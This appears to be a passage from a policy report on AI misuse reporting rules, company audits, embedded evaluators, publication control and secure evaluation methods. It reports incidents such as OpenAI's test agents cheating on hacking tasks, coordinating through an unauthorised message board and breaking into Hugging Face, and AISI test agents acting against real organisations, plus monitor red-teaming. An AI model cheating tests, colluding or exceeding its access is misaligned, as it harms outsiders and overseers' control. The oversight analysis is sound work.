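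In California, the provider probably wouldn't have to tell anyone. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight". The $20 million is far below the $1 billion threshold, and criminals were running the operation. The law also might not treat a dozen break-ins as one incident.

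The Binance theft caused a loss of $6.34 billion, more than six times the threshold. But if the hackers told the AI tool what to do at each step, the theft would probably not count because of the wording about oversight. If the tool ran on a model too small for SB 53 to cover, its developer would have no duty to report the theft anyway.

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but that makes no difference to a case that neither state requires companies to report.

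The European rules go further. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, expressly including a cyberattack. If the group had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the company would have two days. If the group had used the model only to write threatening letters, the 15-day limit for serious harm to health or property might apply, or no limit might apply. After the first report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company still has to decide whether the breach was "serious", and could decide that it wasn't if it wants to avoid attention.

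The AI Office doesn't have to publish these incident reports, so the public might never hear of a case unless the provider described it in a threat report.

In all three places, the deadline starts only when the company learns something, so a provider can avoid reporting by not searching its logs. The Code reduces this temptation by requiring signatories to monitor their models after release. The deadline never starts if a criminal uses an open-weight model on a private machine.

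Other laws require reports of particular crimes. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, whether or not AI was involved. European data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to report a theft of personal data. Most of the dozen victims would have to report the theft if they were in the EU, but most of them would not know that the thieves had used AI.

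Under California's SB 53, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives readers some reason to believe a company's description of its safeguards, but a company can accurately describe a weak safeguard without breaking the law.

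If the information a company supplies isn't enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model through an API or by other means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do this. To learn how many extortionists use the model, the Commission would have to demand figures or samples from the logs, and the Act doesn't specify whether a demand for information can include users' conversations.

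### The American federal government

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell which kinds of misuse the government tests for, or what happens if a model does badly.

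Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models tested and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

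Anthropic (2026) has proposed its own version of federal disclosure rules. Developers would publish a system card with every major release, a summary of their tests for four categories of risk, and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic already publishes such documents, so most of this would require little extra work from it, but less open competitors would have to do the same. Anthropic accepts that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI.

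Without a federal reporting law, members of Congress often have to ask companies for answers. After Anthropic disclosed the break-ins during its test runs, Rep. Greg Casar of Texas sent it a list of questions. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered several of them, including which models and what period the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic can now say that the three incidents were the only ones. A letter from one member can't compel testimony or documents the way a congressional subpoena can.

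### Europe's researcher access as a possible model

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires some online platforms and search engines to share data with outside researchers. It applies to those the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For data that isn't public, they apply to a national regulator, which can order the platform to provide it.

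To use the second route, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. They must show that they can keep the data secure, that they need it to study a systemic risk in the EU, and that they will publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change the order if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way of meeting the request. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment so that they never take the data away.

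If a rule like Article 40 covered AI usage data, a regulator would decide whether a study took place and which data researchers could see, though the company could object. Anthropic made both decisions in the pilot where METR, Stanford and Oxford studied Claude's logs. Researchers could also ask several providers the same question, which would help them study criminals who spread their work across companies.

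The Digital Services Act already applies to some AI services, and Anthropic has published a transparency report under it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. But designating the search feature would not necessarily open everything else people type into the chatbot to outside scrutiny.

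Article 40 has a mixed record so far. The detailed rules for data that isn't public took effect only on October 29, 2025, more than a year and a half after the act fully applied. Even access to public data has caused disputes. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get such data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access. A provider that dislikes outside scrutiny could be just as slow with its logs, which are much more sensitive than public posts.

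Privacy is the strongest objection to copying the scheme. Many people write on social media for an audience, but someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce expects nobody to read the conversation. Removing names doesn't solve this, because Zaman and Garimella could still infer a lot from anonymised conversations. Secure rooms and summaries reduce the risk, but someone still has to read some conversations to check whether a classifier labelled them correctly.

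A provider might also delete the evidence of business customers' past misuse before the regulator approves a study of it. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide on an application, and Anthropic's rule for its most capable models normally requires it to keep those customers' conversations for only 30 days. A workable scheme would have to let researchers apply to study future traffic, or let the regulator order a provider to preserve a sample. Preserving a sample would mean keeping private conversations longer than their authors expected.

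The researchers would also have to choose their sample carefully, because a purely random one would contain hardly any misuse. They would learn more by reading some of the conversations that the provider's classifiers had flagged and a random sample of those that had scored just below the cut-off. This could give them a reasonable estimate of how often the flags are right and some idea of what the classifiers narrowly miss, but they would still not find misuse that looks entirely innocent.

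## Auditing the company, and who decides what is published

No test of the public service could have revealed that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for about 50,000 contractors. An auditor of the company might have found out by listing every way people reach the model and counting the classifier flags from each. Even innocent users set off some false alarms, so months without a single flag from tens of thousands of people would have stood out.

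### What an organisational audit examines

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides auditing into three layers. A model-level audit checks what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. A system-level audit checks whether logging, account controls, usage monitoring and incident response work in the live service. A governance-level audit checks how the company approves releases, overrules warnings and reports problems to its board. The paper is about internal auditors, who report directly to the board, but an outside auditor can examine the same layers.

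They think model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Findings about governance last longest, since companies seldom change who has authority over what. The contractor gap was a system-level failure, since the classifiers themselves worked.

| Evidence | What an auditor could learn about misuse | Main weakness |
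|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Whether the company found each case itself or heard about it from a victim, and how long that took | They omit cases nobody noticed |
| Decision logs | Who loosened a filter or released a model despite a warning, and why | Staff may write less down if they expect auditors to read it |
| Staff interviews | Whether reviewers have time to read the alerts, and which problems never reached a report | Staff may fear for their jobs |
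| Live checks of monitoring | Whether a planted harmful request raises a flag on every route to the model | They cover only the kinds of misuse the auditor thought of |

These kinds of evidence are most useful together. If a company's records show that staff closed every alert within a day, an auditor might conclude that the reviewers are keeping up. In an interview, a reviewer might say that they close the last few hundred alerts unread each evening. The auditor could then check the logs to see how long anyone had each alert open.

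### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal whose lead author is the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues for auditing the whole company. The four kinds of risk it covers are misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

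| Level | What the auditors rely on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells them; conclusions are mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer unchecked statements; conclusions cover the company's risks more broadly | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
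| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches 90% of fraudsters. At the lowest level, an auditor might check the company's calculation. With more access, the auditor could draw accounts from the logs and redo the calculation, but would still be trusting that the logs were complete. At AAL-4, the completeness of the logs would also need proof.

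An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or releases a new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change.

Most of this is voluntary in the United States, but Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will require audits. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, and publish summaries. AVERI, the auditing organisation that Brundage leads, endorsed the bill. But a compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules that apply to it, so it might never measure how much misuse the company's monitoring misses.

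### Checking a claim about monitoring

Suppose a provider has a million active accounts in one month. Its monitoring flags 2,000 of them, and staff confirm that 400 belong to fraudsters. Whether the provider catches most fraudsters, as it claims, depends on how many are among the 998,000 accounts it did not flag. If C is the number caught and M the number missed, the miss rate is M / (M + C).

To estimate M, an auditor needs a complete list of accounts, including closed ones, and has to sample from it at random without warning the company. Otherwise the company could leave out accounts that reflect badly on it or review the sampled ones before the auditor does. Reviewers then read each sampled account's conversations. To protect users, they could work on the company's machines, with names and contact details masked and each account they open logged, and take away only the counts. Accounts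 under zero data retention have no conversations to read, so the auditor should report them as unchecked.

If the reviewers read 3,000 accounts and find three fraudsters, the rate is one in a thousand, which implies about 998 fraudsters among all the unflagged accounts. The estimated miss rate is 998 / (998 + 400), or 71%. But with a count this small, the reviewers could easily have found one or seven by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 200 to 2,900, so the miss rate could be from 34% to 88%. The provider's claim is probably wrong, but it could still be true.

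A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to review. Each row below assumes that one sampled account in a thousand belongs to a fraudster and that reviewing an account takes 20 minutes.

| Accounts reviewed | Fraudsters found | 95% interval for the miss rate | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6% to 93% | About 330 hours |
| 3,000 | 3 | 34% to 88% | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 30 | 63% to 78% | 10,000 hours |

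Even finding no fraudsters in 3,000 accounts would leave the miss rate uncertain. The upper bound on their share would be about one in a thousand (3/3,000), so the miss rate could still be as high as 71%.

Random sampling is impractical for finding very rare misuse. Suppose ten of the million account holders want help with a biological weapon and the provider has caught five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the other five in a random sample, the auditor would have to review about 45% of all accounts.

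The auditor can do better by looking hardest where misuse is most likely. Suppose that, in another month, 20,000 of the unflagged accounts scored just below the classifier's cut-off and the other 978,000 scored low. The auditor reviews 2,000 of the first group and finds 20 fraudsters, then reviews 1,000 of the second and finds none. Scaling up each group separately gives

M ≈ (20,000 × 20/2,000) + (978,000 × 0/1,000) = 200

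The 95% interval for the near-misses alone is about 120 to 310. If the provider again caught 400 fraudsters, it missed at least about 23% of them, and the auditor needed to check only 3,000 accounts to establish this. But the low-scoring group could still contain up to about 2,900 more fraudsters, because a thousand clean accounts are weak evidence about nearly a million. A small targeted sample can therefore show that monitoring fails, but showing that it works takes a large random sample of accounts that look innocent.

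Tips from outsiders are another kind of targeted sample. If banks, police and other companies have reported 30 fraudsters' accounts to the provider, the auditor can look up how many the monitoring had already flagged. If it had flagged 12, it missed 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 75%. This check doesn't require anyone to read strangers' conversations. The estimate covers only frauds that someone outside noticed and traced to the provider. Those may be unusually large or careless, so the monitoring may do worse on the rest.

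Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly judge one innocent account in a thousand to be a fraudster's, a sample of 3,000 will produce about three false positives, as many as the auditor found in the first example. A second reviewer should therefore check every account the first one flags. The auditor can also add some known fraudsters' accounts to the sample. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of these, the auditor can divide the number of fraudsters found among the other accounts by 0.8 to correct for some of those the reviewers missed.

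METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used a simpler version of this check to test whether OpenAI had provided complete records of what its AI agents had done. The researchers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the records for the action behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. A sample of 100 was enough because they were looking for gaps of a few percent, but it would be far too small for finding one fraudster in a thousand.

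Auditors can also attack a company's monitoring. METR lists two such three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, and both turned up new vulnerabilities. They tested how the companies monitor their own AI agents, but the same approach would work on systems that monitor customers. It reveals ways to get past a monitor, but not how many people already use them.

### Evaluators inside the company

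Outside evaluators usually arrive shortly before a model's release and leave soon after, whereas embedded evaluators work inside the company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. In the same essay, he gave a good reason for having them when he conceded that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

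Days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will red-team models and test safeguards, among other work, and both tasks bear on misuse. Embedded evaluators will also be able to talk to employees and follow the decisions behind a release. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

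A bank supervisor works for a regulator, and the bank can't replace one it finds too strict. Anthropic, by contrast, chose Faculty and is paying for the work, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has some interest in their trusting the technology.

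Anthropic's own proposal for federal rules had set a higher standard. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says the proposal would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, presumably apart from the fee. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one. A joint investment as large as Anthropic and Accenture's looks like the kind of tie the proposal was meant to exclude.

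Somebody has to pay for audits, and no public fund existed when Anthropic made its choice. METR's policy is to take no payment from companies for its assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. It relies on donors, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Few other evaluators could raise that much. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends exploring other ways to fund audits and, in the meantime, disclosing all financial relationships and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

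In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed including them in federal legislation. A law could settle who appoints the evaluators, which a company's voluntary promise can't do convincingly.

### What the companies promised and what they reportedly sought

Anthropic's Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people who knew about the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion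 included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working inside two AI companies at once.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the two people's timeline. Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but one of the people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

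Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but a new firm needs Anthropic's approval for its reports until it has become familiar with the models. OpenAI denied seeking a right of approval over entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators are free to mention any substantial cuts.

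The story relies on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. A right to approve reports from new firms is editorial control, even if temporary. If Faculty counts as a new firm, the company with the deepest access to Anthropic would also need Anthropic's approval for its reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside evaluators who independently tested an OpenAI model that was already public could publish without the company's approval. Those who tested a model before its release signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

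A company's right to remove secrets from a report is weaker than a right to approve it, because the company can't block the whole report. But if the company can remove anything that isn't already public, the difference may be small, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

### How scope shaped the Hugging Face investigation

The clearest example of such terms in practice is METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody told the agents to attack it, so this was not misuse by a person. OpenAI was testing them on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

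Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the question about whether the test itself had contributed.

These questions produced a detailed account of the agents but very little about the company. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's plans to fix the problems, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, although it has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR's report describes what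 individual agents were thinking when they joined the attack, but does not establish whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

If an investigation of misuse had the same limits, auditors could describe one fraudster's conversations in detail without asking how many other fraudsters the provider had missed.

The researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had also locked its own researchers out of the model, so the restriction may have been a reasonable precaution. But it meant they could not rerun the situation with small changes to see what would have made the agents behave differently.

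OpenAI also controlled which records the researchers saw. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 records found with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigation was originally planned to end after two days, and METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

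There were more than a thousand very long records, too many for three people to read even with the extra time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attackers had been agents running the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but says it can't rule them out.

OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. It could remove any non-public information, and it cut some details about how the main model was trained. METR's private report had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement on the first page, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

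METR also discloses that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its researchers were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions. Readers cannot learn from a redaction statement what an evaluator chose not to write.

OpenAI could probably have avoided all outside scrutiny. Goyal and colleagues say that METR conducted the only external investigation of the breach, and that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53.

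### Confidentiality and independence

AI companies have good reasons to want control over what evaluators publish. A training method may be expensive to develop, and once a rival has read about it, legal action can't take that knowledge back. Some secrecy also protects the public, since a report that explains what a monitor misses can help people evade it. Companies also store conversations and business data belonging to their customers, who never agreed to an audit.

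Evaluators can be targets themselves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a small evaluator that holds secrets from several AI companies would be very attractive to spies, and probably easier to break into than the companies.

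Confidentiality can also get evaluators more information. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand records that included the agents' raw reasoning, and it might have offered only summaries if METR had been free to publish everything. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored their own use of AI. In return, METR could disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

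Letting a company read a draft can also prevent mistakes. METR's researchers at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

One argument for having an independent party decide what is published is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and an audit finding. For example, a rival could use the share of traffic that a monitor reads to infer how much the company spends on monitoring, and a regulator needs the same number to work out how much misuse could pass unread. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. If the company makes the final decision, it will be tempted to treat embarrassing facts as trade secrets, especially when it is about to sell shares to the public.

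If a company has the right to approve reports, readers see only the ones it has approved. They can't know whether it has abused that right, so a favourable report is weak evidence even if the company never has. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also leave out criticism without being asked.

Financial auditing suggests a way to reconcile these interests. Auditors see a company's confidential accounts and keep most of what they see to themselves, but the company can't rewrite their opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text.

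In a misuse audit, this would let a company remove the description of an unfixed weakness but not the statement that its monitoring had missed 60% of reported fraudsters. The company and its evaluator would still disagree about which details are secrets and which are findings. Someone else would have to settle those disputes, and nobody has that role under the current voluntary arrangements.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

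Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and described them as forthcoming. But OpenAI had invited METR in, and staff may be more guarded with an auditor their managers did not want.

Employees who aren't sure what they may share could say too little, and an auditor might mistake their silence for a lack of problems. The risk is greater if they think they could lose their jobs for talking.

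A company can legitimately limit what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited. But it can agree on those limits with the auditor in advance, let the auditor interview people without managers present, and promise not to retaliate against anyone who keeps to the agreement.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a public chatbot on their own initiative don't have to negotiate with the company over what they publish. But to find out whether the chatbot will help a scammer, they have to ask for what a scammer would ask for, which the company's rules usually forbid. The company could close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

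American researchers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. It is unclear whether using prompts to get around a model's safeguards could count as unauthorised access. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and a study of whether a chatbot will write propaganda might not qualify as security research.

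A safe harbour would protect researchers who meet certain conditions from such consequences. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that policymakers and developers create safe harbours for good-faith safety research, limited to people who follow established good practice. Reasonable conditions might include staying out of other users' data, never using a harmful answer, and giving the provider time to fix a weakness before publishing it. A company can offer this protection itself but can also withdraw it, whereas a law would cover every provider. But if the law only prevented lawsuits, a provider could still close a critic's account.

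Safe harbours need limits, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against a liability gap, in which a careless researcher hurts someone and the victim has no one to sue. Criminals could also claim to be researchers when a provider catches them.

Requiring researchers to register with the provider would expose people who falsely claimed to be researchers. But the provider would then know which accounts to treat differently, so the researchers would no longer be testing what a criminal would face. They could instead register with a university or regulator, which would confirm their identity only after the provider had caught them.

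## Security risks, and ways to check without seeing everything

Even an honest audit can help attackers. An outsider with deep access to a model is one more person they could steal it from, and criminals may learn from published findings which tricks work or which behaviour the provider watches for.

### What can leak through an auditor

A foreign intelligence service would probably want the weights most, so it could run the model without the provider's filters or logs. A rival might settle for details of how the developer built the model. A criminal needs neither, because a login for a helpful-only version would be enough, and many auditors have to use that version.

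*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that outside access can endanger trade secrets and a company's controls against misuse. One organisation told NTIA that auditors need the same access as someone who had stolen the weights to learn what a thief could do. Giving auditors the access they need to best measure the danger of theft therefore also creates new opportunities for theft.

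In the closest known case, people used a model without permission but did not steal its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its skill at hacking. A small group on the chat service Discord gained access anyway. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's report that one member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work evaluating them. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's usual format, which a data breach at another company had revealed. Most of this account comes from one anonymous source. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond a contractor's systems.

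David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have got in, but that was a guess.

There seems to be no public case of an outside auditor leaking a leading AI company's model weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because outside auditors rarely have access to them.

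Auditors can also lose control of a model they are allowed to use. *Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test that AISI ran in July 2026 with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The incident was not misuse, but a criminal who broke into a similar testing system would find capable models with weakened safeguards.

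AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and rethought its test design, and by October it could resume most of its work. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends giving agents short-lived credentials and rehearsing emergency shutdowns, and warns testers not to rely on a model's own safeguards. A small auditor may struggle to afford all these measures.

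### What a published finding can teach

It is harder to show that a published finding about AI misuse has helped an attacker, because a provider may never detect a fraudster who used the finding to evade its monitoring. Members of the Discord group reportedly built simple websites with Mythos and avoided hacking prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them, but they may have thought of this without any published finding.

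The evidence is better in computer security. The automated attack that Google reported in November 2026 exploited flaws that already had patches, so the attackers could have worked from published information.

Secrecy also puts people at risk, because they can't protect themselves from a danger they haven't heard of. Suppose a few criminals use a flaw in a popular program to break into 10 companies a week. The vendor then releases a patch and publishes the flaw. Many more criminals learn about it, and there are 100 break-ins in the first week. But as companies install the patch, the number halves every week, so the total comes to 100 + 50 + 25 + …, or about 200. If the vendor had kept quiet, the original criminals would have reached 200 victims in 20 weeks and carried on. Publishing is therefore better unless something else would have stopped them sooner.

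If the finding is a way to make a virus more dangerous, the number doesn't halve each week, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software. A vaccine might take years to develop and distribute, and the method would still work on anyone unvaccinated. If no threat actor knew the method beforehand, publishing it would create the danger.

When someone finds a trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, the provider of a hosted model can fix its filter for all customers at once, which is faster than waiting for thousands of companies to install a patch. If the model is open-weight, its developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. The same trick may also work on other companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one provider may leave the others vulnerable.

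Defenders often need less detail than attackers. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week, according to CEPA, and warned that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Power grid operators could act on that warning without knowing which commands the model had used.

But a warning without details is hard to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and Lindner wasn't sure how much of the supposed danger was real. A warning from AISI is more credible than one from Anthropic because AISI doesn't sell the model.

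### Telling some people first

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor and waits, often 90 days, before publishing it. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the vendor time to write a patch, and the deadline discourages the vendor from ignoring the problem.

Anthropic did something similar with Mythos by giving the 40 companies time to fix their software before a wider release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. Each company in an early group can fix its own software, but it also adds people who might leak access. Adding Mozilla was probably worth that risk because so many people use Firefox. The case is much weaker for a company whose software few people use.

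Safeguards can get similar treatment. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which specialists look for weaknesses and help the companies fix them. A fixed deadline for publishing such weaknesses would pressure a slow company to fix them, but it would be hard to tell when the company had finished, because a filter may block the exact prompt a researcher reported and still miss a reworded version.

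A 90-day disclosure deadline makes little sense for biological weapons, because a recipe is just as dangerous after 90 days. An auditor could instead publish how serious the finding is at once, give the details to the developer and a few government specialists, and keep them from everyone else indefinitely. The public would then have to trust the few people who had seen the details. Technical tools can reduce the trust needed, at least for claims about how a model performed on a test.

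### Running approved tests on the company's machines

An interface can let auditors test a model's internals without giving them a copy of the weights. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) follow Casper and colleagues in calling this "de facto white-box access."

The company could first give the auditor a mock model that accepts the same commands as the real one but contains no secrets. The auditor uses it to write a test, such as a program that looks for signs of knowledge about nerve agents in the model's activations. The company's staff read the program to check what it would send back. If they approve it, they run it on the real model and return only the agreed output, perhaps one score per topic.

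Limiting the size of the output protects the weights well. A model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 200 gigabytes. If the interface released at most one megabyte a day, copying the model through it would take 200,000 days, or more than 500 years. But a size limit does little to protect design details such as the number of layers, which usually fits in a single byte. The company has to rely on its reviewers to notice a program that would reveal them.

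The auditor has to trust the company even more, because the company could run the program on a safer model and report that model's score. Running the program costs little more than running an ordinary test, so the main expense is paying people to write and review the programs.

Anthropic's pilot with METR, Stanford and Oxford applied much the same idea to usage logs. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies had apparently not given outside evaluators full access to model internals. Tlaie and Farrell would have preferred evaluators to work at the company, as some now do, but did not think this was feasible in 2025.

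### Two secrets in one enclave

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 secret questions about cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and a company has a secret model. The auditor doesn't want to send the questions through an API, because the company might train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The company won't hand over the model's weights either.

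They could run the test in a secure enclave, a form of confidential computing in which the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer. If anyone changed the software, the hash would change too.
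3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it agreed to. It also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in the signed report, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The company sends in its weights and the auditor sends in its questions, both encrypted. Each also reviews the other's code. A party can hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
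5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

If the model gives 30 harmful answers, both parties can accept a score of 3% even though neither has seen the other's secret.

Google DeepMind has tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August. The auditing organisation AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from MLCommons, a group that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model's answers left the enclave, rather than only a score, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the exchange, reports in *PySyft used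 for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

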